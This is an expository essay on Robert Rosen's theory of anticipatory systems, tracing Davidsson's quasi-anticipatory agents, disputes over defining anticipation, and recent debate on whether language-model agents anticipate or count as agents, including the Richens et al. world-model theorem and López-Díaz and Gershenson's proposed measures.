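The Lund group (Bertil Ekdahl, Eric Astor and Paul Davidsson) published their design in 1994 and 1995. Software agents at the time were mostly of two kinds. Reactive agents matched what they sensed to a fixed rule and acted at once, which made them fast but shortsighted. Deliberative agents planned before acting, which could take too long in a changing environment. The group used Rosen's architecture to combine the two, with a reactive program as the system and a slower program that monitors it.

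Davidsson developed a simpler version, the quasi-anticipatory agent, which predicts only what the reactive layer would do if left alone. The reactive layer senses and acts continuously. Meanwhile the other layer, called the anticipator, repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current model of the world and the current reactive rules.
2. Run the copies forward, letting the copied rules choose each action and the model supply the result.
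3. Check each predicted state against a list of undesired ones.
4. If an undesired state turns up, alter the real reactive rules so that the agent avoids it.
5. Start again from the latest observations.

Suppose two robots collect targets along a row of squares, and each always heads for the nearest one. Robot Y is on square 0 and robot X on square 6, with targets on squares 2 and 12. X is four squares from the first target and six from the second, so it sets off towards the first. Y reaches that target in two moves. X, now on square 4, turns round and reaches the other target after ten moves in total. If X has an anticipator, the anticipator predicts that Y will get to the first target sooner and makes the reactive layer ignore it. X then reaches the second target in six moves.

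Davidsson tested agents of this kind in simulated grid worlds, including mazes where a purely reactive agent could go round in circles and games where agents competed for targets. The agents that could predict did better. The test was easy because the worlds were small and the agents had good models of them. In the example above, if Y breaks down on square 1, X gains nothing and may leave a target that nobody else will collect. From 2004 to 2007, a European project called MindRaces applied anticipation to robotics, although it drew more on psychology and machine learning than on Rosen.

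Davidsson's agent is an ordinary computer program, so for Rosen it is a mechanism. It still meets his 1985 definition of an anticipatory system, so a system can be anticipatory in that sense without closure or anything noncomputable.

### Disputes over the definition

Ekdahl came to doubt that this was enough. He later distinguished true anticipatory systems, which form and interpret their own models, from semi-anticipatory ones, which run models someone else has given them, and he put computer programs in the second group. The division captures a real difference between a robot and its designer, but it gives more weight to where a model came from than to how it is used. Plants that respond to day length don't form that response during their own lives either, because they inherit it.

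The Belgian researcher Daniel Dubois, who started a series of conferences on computing anticipatory systems in 1997, drew a different line. In weak anticipation, a system relies on predictions from a model. In strong anticipation there is no separate model, because the equation for the system's next state contains that next state. Dubois illustrated this with the logistic map, a simple equation for a population limited by crowding. In the usual form,

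x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)),

crowding depends on the present population, and the numbers jump about chaotically. From 0.2 they go to 0.64, 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82. Dubois let crowding depend on the next population instead:

x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t+1)).

Now the numbers go from 0.2 to 0.44, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.74, and settle at 0.75. The change removes the chaos, but the reference to the future is easy to remove by solving for x(t+1). The result, 4x(t)/(1 + 4x(t)), depends only on the present state, so the system is reactive in Rosen's sense.

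Some of Dubois's equations have more than one solution. If x(t) = 4x(t+1)(1 − x(t+1)) and the present value is 0.64, the next value can be 0.2 or 0.8. Something outside the equation has to determine which, and the equation does not specify how.

Ron Chrisley argued in 2002 that the basic equation for an anticipatory system leaves out too much. A definition needs to specify both when an anticipation occurs and what time it is about. The system and its surroundings affect each other, so a useful model may need to predict how the system's actions will change what it senses next. Chrisley also required the anticipation to be part of the system that has it. A greenhouse does not anticipate the weather if its heater is controlled by a weather service's forecast, because the prediction is made outside the greenhouse.

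Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker made a more basic objection in 2000. They started from autonomy, the way an organism sustains itself through its interactions with its surroundings, and treated anticipation as an ability to shape those interactions in advance. A cheetah stalking a gazelle adjusts its approach to the ground and to the gazelle's alertness, perhaps without a distinct inner model that predicts how the hunt will unfold. On this view, Rosen's definition puts too much weight on the model and too little on the prediction's purpose. Davidsson's robot, for example, correctly predicts the loss of a target, but its survival does not depend on getting one.

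## From 2024: whether present AI systems anticipate and count as agents

Davidsson's robot had nothing at stake in its own predictions, and since 2024 several theorists drawing on Rosen have raised similar objections to present AI systems. Some deny that an AI system has a model that runs ahead of events. Others object that its goals belong to its designers, or that it does not make and repair its own parts. A system could avoid one of these objections and still be open to the others.

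### The case against

Johannes Jaeger and four co-authors argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that agency is not computational. Before an organism can reason about anything, it must work out what matters in surroundings that contain far more than it could attend to. In their view, an algorithm never meets this problem because its rules already fix what its symbols stand for and what it can do with them. They define agency as the capacity to start actions according to one's own norms. An organism's most basic norm, which comes from self-production, is to do whatever keeps it alive.

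Jaeger and colleagues require much less for anticipation in organisms than in machines. They count a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient as anticipating, since evolution has given it a habit that usually leads to food. But they call machines "purely reactive" even when the machines simulate future steps, because someone else has chosen the task. Rosen used "reactive" for systems with no predictive model. A program that simulates future steps has such a model, and on Jaeger and colleagues' account it lacks only a goal of its own.

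The argument about relevance seems weaker than the argument about goals. Jaeger and his co-authors say that an algorithm cannot solve problems that its rules do not contain "explicitly or implicitly". But a language model learns in training, without being told, which sentences in a long document bear on a question, so "implicitly" has to be read broadly enough to include what it learns. If everything a system learns was implicit in its rules, then a bacterium's habits were equally implicit in its chemistry.

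Soto-Astorga and Letelier call large language models and deep reinforcement learning systems "reactive" in Rosen's sense. Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to earn a reward. Both kinds of system compute their next state from earlier states and a set of parameters. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that these systems contain compressed statistics of their training data but no model that runs faster than the world. They add that a reactive system cannot make a mistake, because a mistake requires the system to have a norm of its own. For an organism, that norm is to keep its organization intact.

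Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, concede more. Their main subject is consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism and cannot come from computation alone. But they accept that an economy, a corporate strategy or some AI networks may qualify as anticipatory. What these lack is closure to efficient causation, since people build and maintain their predictive models, while an organism makes and repairs its own. (A footnote in the same paper nevertheless groups classical computing architectures with thermostats, as reactive.)

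### What makes a system reactive

If computing the next state from earlier ones makes a system reactive, then Rosen's architecture, including the greenhouse with its computer, is reactive too. The same applies to the regulatory network that Soto-Astorga and Letelier treat as an organism's model, since they call it a "bona fide dynamical system" and the state of such a system develops from its earlier states. The premise therefore cannot distinguish AI systems from organisms.

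Their argument about probability has a similar problem. They say that a distribution over next tokens only summarizes past correlations, and they cite Louie's view that Rosen's theory has nothing to do with probability. But they also describe an observer who records how often an organism answers each signal with each action and tabulates the conditional probabilities. They stress that the table is only the observer's description and that an underlying dynamical system produces the behavior. The same is true of a language model, whose distribution over tokens is an output that doesn't settle what the network computes to produce it.

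In a footnote, Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that no computation can match its surroundings physically, because a computation stays the same whatever hardware runs it. But Rosen's modeling relation does not require a physical match. The rule for the cooling coffee, for example, is plain arithmetic.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier also revise Rosen's idea of a good prediction. Rosen compared a model's forecast with a future that unfolds independently, but an organism's actions help shape the world it meets next. For example, the oxygen that early bacteria released was at first a poison, but later lineages came to depend on it. Soto-Astorga and Letelier therefore ask whether the actions a model selects keep producing a world in which the model still works. They deny that a reactive system can shape its surroundings in this way. Yet a program that writes code encounters the results of its earlier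 edits when it reopens a file, and even a thermostat settles into a stable pattern with its room. Their further condition is that the loop must help keep the system in existence, which the thermostat's does not, so this argument, too, depends on self-production.

### What a competent agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently flexible agent must have learned a world model, which they define as an approximation to the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a is the agent's action and s′ is the next state. Their result counters the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior needs no internal one.

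The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, and the probabilities never change. It receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer alternatives. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

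|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action works half the time and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.24 of the truth for n = 11, 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. But for a rare outcome with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at n = 101 is about 0.005, so the agent can meet the standard without having learned about that outcome.

The proof makes the agent choose between two outcomes. For example, a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is to push 100 times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent robot picks "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It switches near 70, so an outsider can work out the probability from its choices alone. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when k is close to 70, where the two outcomes are about equally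 likely, but a wrong choice far from 70 would lower its chance of success too much.

Agents that pursue only next-step goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal that must be met immediately after its first action, whatever the value of a given transition probability. That value cannot be inferred from the agent's choices, so no method could extract a world model from them.

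They also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behavior. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents managed longer goals. This suggests the method may still work when the assumptions don't strictly hold. However, the theorem does not cover settings that are only partly visible and keep changing, such as a real office or computer network. It also does not show that any particular language model is competent enough to satisfy its condition.

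### Whether the recovered model is one in Rosen's sense

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites both Rosen's 1985 book and the theorem, but "model" has a slightly different meaning in each. The recovered probabilities do satisfy much of the modeling relation. If we encode the present state and an action, apply the probabilities and decode the result, we get the right chances for what happens next. Unlike a minute-by-minute table of coffee temperatures, the probabilities also cover what happens when the agent intervenes.

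An agent's model may still leave out some of the causes. Suppose a heater and its indicator light always come on in the same time step. A robot can plan equally well whether the heater switches on the light or the light's circuit switches on the heater, and the difference matters only when someone removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal without learning which one causes the other. An earlier paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that adapting to enough changes in the environment does require a causal model. By Rosen's standard, then, an agent that can adapt to new environments has a better claim to having a model than one that can handle only new goals.

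A larger gap is that the agent may not use its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved only that the policy encodes one. A robot could carry a table listing the best action for every state and goal. An outsider could recover the probabilities from the robot's choices, even though the robot only looks up entries and never computes a future state. Rosen required the prediction to occur inside the system and to change what the effectors do. Whoever calculated the table may have anticipated the future, but the robot is more like the gut bacteria that prepare for maltose when they meet lactose.

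### A thermostat, a planner and a language-model agent

The table applies the conditions that Soto-Astorga and Letelier list, the last of which goes beyond Rosen's 1985 definition. The planner is a program that simulates each available action and picks the one with the best result. The language-model agent can run commands on a computer and writes down a prediction before it acts.

| Condition | Thermostat | Planner | Language-model agent |
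|---|---|---|---|
| It contains a model of itself or its surroundings | No | Yes | Yes, as far as its predictions are reliable |
| The model gives a later state in advance | No | Yes | Yes |
| The prediction changes what the system does | No | Yes | Only if a different prediction would lead to a different action |
| Acting on the prediction preserves the system's own organization | No | Not usually | Not usually |

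Suppose the language-model agent is about to delete a folder. It writes that the deletion will break a program, and it makes a backup first. This may be anticipation, or the agent might have made the backup regardless of what it wrote. To test this, an experimenter could change the written prediction to "nothing depends on this folder" and run the agent again. If the agent no longer makes a backup, the prediction was affecting its action. If it still makes one, the written prediction may have had no effect, although the network could still contain a prediction that it did not write down.

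The same network makes the prediction and chooses the action, so the model is not a separate part of the agent, but Soto-Astorga and Letelier say that a model may be distributed through the whole system. Slow prediction is not a serious obstacle either. The agent may need ten seconds to predict the effect of a command that runs in a millisecond, but the prediction still comes first, because the command doesn't run until the agent issues it.

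By Rosen's 1985 definition, therefore, the planner anticipates, as Davidsson's agents did, and so does the language-model agent whenever its predictions guide its actions. Whether a system meets the criterion in the last row depends on how strictly we read it. A robot vacuum cleaner that predicts when its battery will run down, and returns to its charger in time, preserves something it needs. But people and other machines made its battery, motors and program, so it doesn't meet the criterion if a system must also produce the organization it preserves.

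### The reply from self-production

The critics reply that predictions have no meaning for a system with nothing at stake. A thermostat works equally well set to 5 °C or 30 °C, and neither setting is better for the thermostat. An organism that acts on bad predictions may die. Jaeger and colleagues argue that motivation comes from this possibility of dying, and that only a system that has to keep producing itself can have goals of its own.

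This is a plausible account of where an organism's goals come from, but a poor reason to change the definition of anticipation. The greenhouse's prediction meets all of Rosen's conditions, whoever chose the target. Jaeger and his co-authors accept that economies anticipate, although economies are not organisms. Self-production is more relevant to agency than to anticipation, but even that connection is uncertain. A dialysis patient relies on a machine to do the work of her kidneys, and her decisions are no less her own. Her cells still produce themselves, but it is not obvious why that should be what makes her decisions her own.

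Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a machine could never become closed to efficient causation through the gradual addition of parts. They rely on Louie's proof that a system either is closed in this sense or is not, and they compare adding parts to stacking bricks to reach the Moon. But an all-or-nothing property can still result from small steps, as when fastening one last link closes a chain into a loop. If small additions could never produce closure, it would be hard to explain how the first cells formed.

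### Four properties in place of one

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that discussions of agency often merge. A system is autonomous if it makes and maintains the constraints it needs to persist, as a cell does but a flame does not. It is goal-directed if its organization steers it towards states in which it can survive. It is an agent if it makes an anticipatory structure that changes how it interacts with its surroundings before the predicted state arrives. It is open-ended if it can change what is possible for it, for instance by acquiring new senses or new ways to act.

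López-Díaz and Gershenson treat these properties as separable rather than as successive stages, because engineered systems and organisms that depend on a host can have some without the others. A thermostat corrects deviations, but its designer chose its sensor, effector and target. A language model on its own does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply or training, and it has no standard of survival. They therefore deny that it is autonomous and give it the same provisional profile as a virus outside its host. They do not rule out artificial agency. A language model could become part of a larger system that maintains itself, and the whole system would then be the candidate for agency.

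They also propose six measurements, and warn that none is enough alone:

| Measurement | What it estimates | Why a high score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic closure | How much of the machinery linking signals to actions the system makes itself | The system may not anticipate |
| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later action, and action later sensing | Ordinary control systems can score high |
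| Anticipatory modulation | Whether internal variables about the future improve predictions and affect behavior | A designer may have supplied the model |
| Affordance reconstruction | How often the system gains new, useful ways to sense and act | Instability can look like novelty |
| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed description generates | Novelty alone is not agency |
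| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | Skill gained for a given cost while the system survives | Someone else may have set the tasks |

The semantic closure score is a weighted fraction. If a robot relies on a camera circuit with weight 3 and a battery gauge with weight 1, and can rebuild only the gauge, it scores 1/4. The score also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. A data center together with its engineers and suppliers would score higher than the computers alone, but the candidate for agency would then include those people.

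Anticipatory modulation has two parts. Investigators first ask whether knowing certain internal variables helps them predict the system's future survival. They then disrupt those variables and see whether the system becomes worse at acting to survive. Editing the language-model agent's prediction about the folder is a crude version of the second part. But someone has to decide what survival means for a language model. If the investigator substitutes success at a task, the standard again comes from outside the system, which is what the critics object to. For now, López-Díaz and Gershenson offer predictions to test. For example, they expect synthetic vesicles that reproduce themselves to score low on anticipation, and say the measures are too permissive if the vesicles come out as strong agents.

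### Comparison with the free energy principle

Prediction is also central to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, a system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it had a statistical model of them and acted to keep its sensations close to what the model predicts. Guénin--Carlut sees a clear resemblance to Rosen's theory but argues that Rosen assumes a modeling relation and uses it to explain behavior, whereas Friston starts from the physical dynamics and derives the description in terms of a model.

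They also disagree about what a theory can take as given. Friston's classical version needs a fixed set of variables and a law for how they change. Rosen thought that contact with the surroundings can make new quantities matter, as with the pendulum. Guénin--Carlut proposes keeping the classical version to describe activity within a given set of variables, and using a newer, relational version by Fields, Friston and others to explain how the set comes about. In the greenhouse, the classical version could describe how the temperature and the heater affect each other, and the relational version would have to explain how humidity came to matter.

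Guénin--Carlut thinks computers avoid this second problem, because the data in memory already determine what the next step will read. This is close to the argument about relevance in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. A language-model agent that decides which file to open chooses what to observe, but only from the observations its tools allow. Choosing from a fixed repertoire in this way is not open-ended in López-Díaz and Gershenson's terms.

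López-Díaz and Gershenson are more critical of the free energy principle. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit its statistical description, so that description cannot distinguish agents from other systems. The boundary between a system and its surroundings is also part of the modeler's description, whereas a cell builds and repairs its own membrane. They therefore look first for an organization that maintains itself, and use the statistics only to describe how it behaves. An AI system designed on Friston's principle would also need such an organization to count as an agent, however well it predicted.
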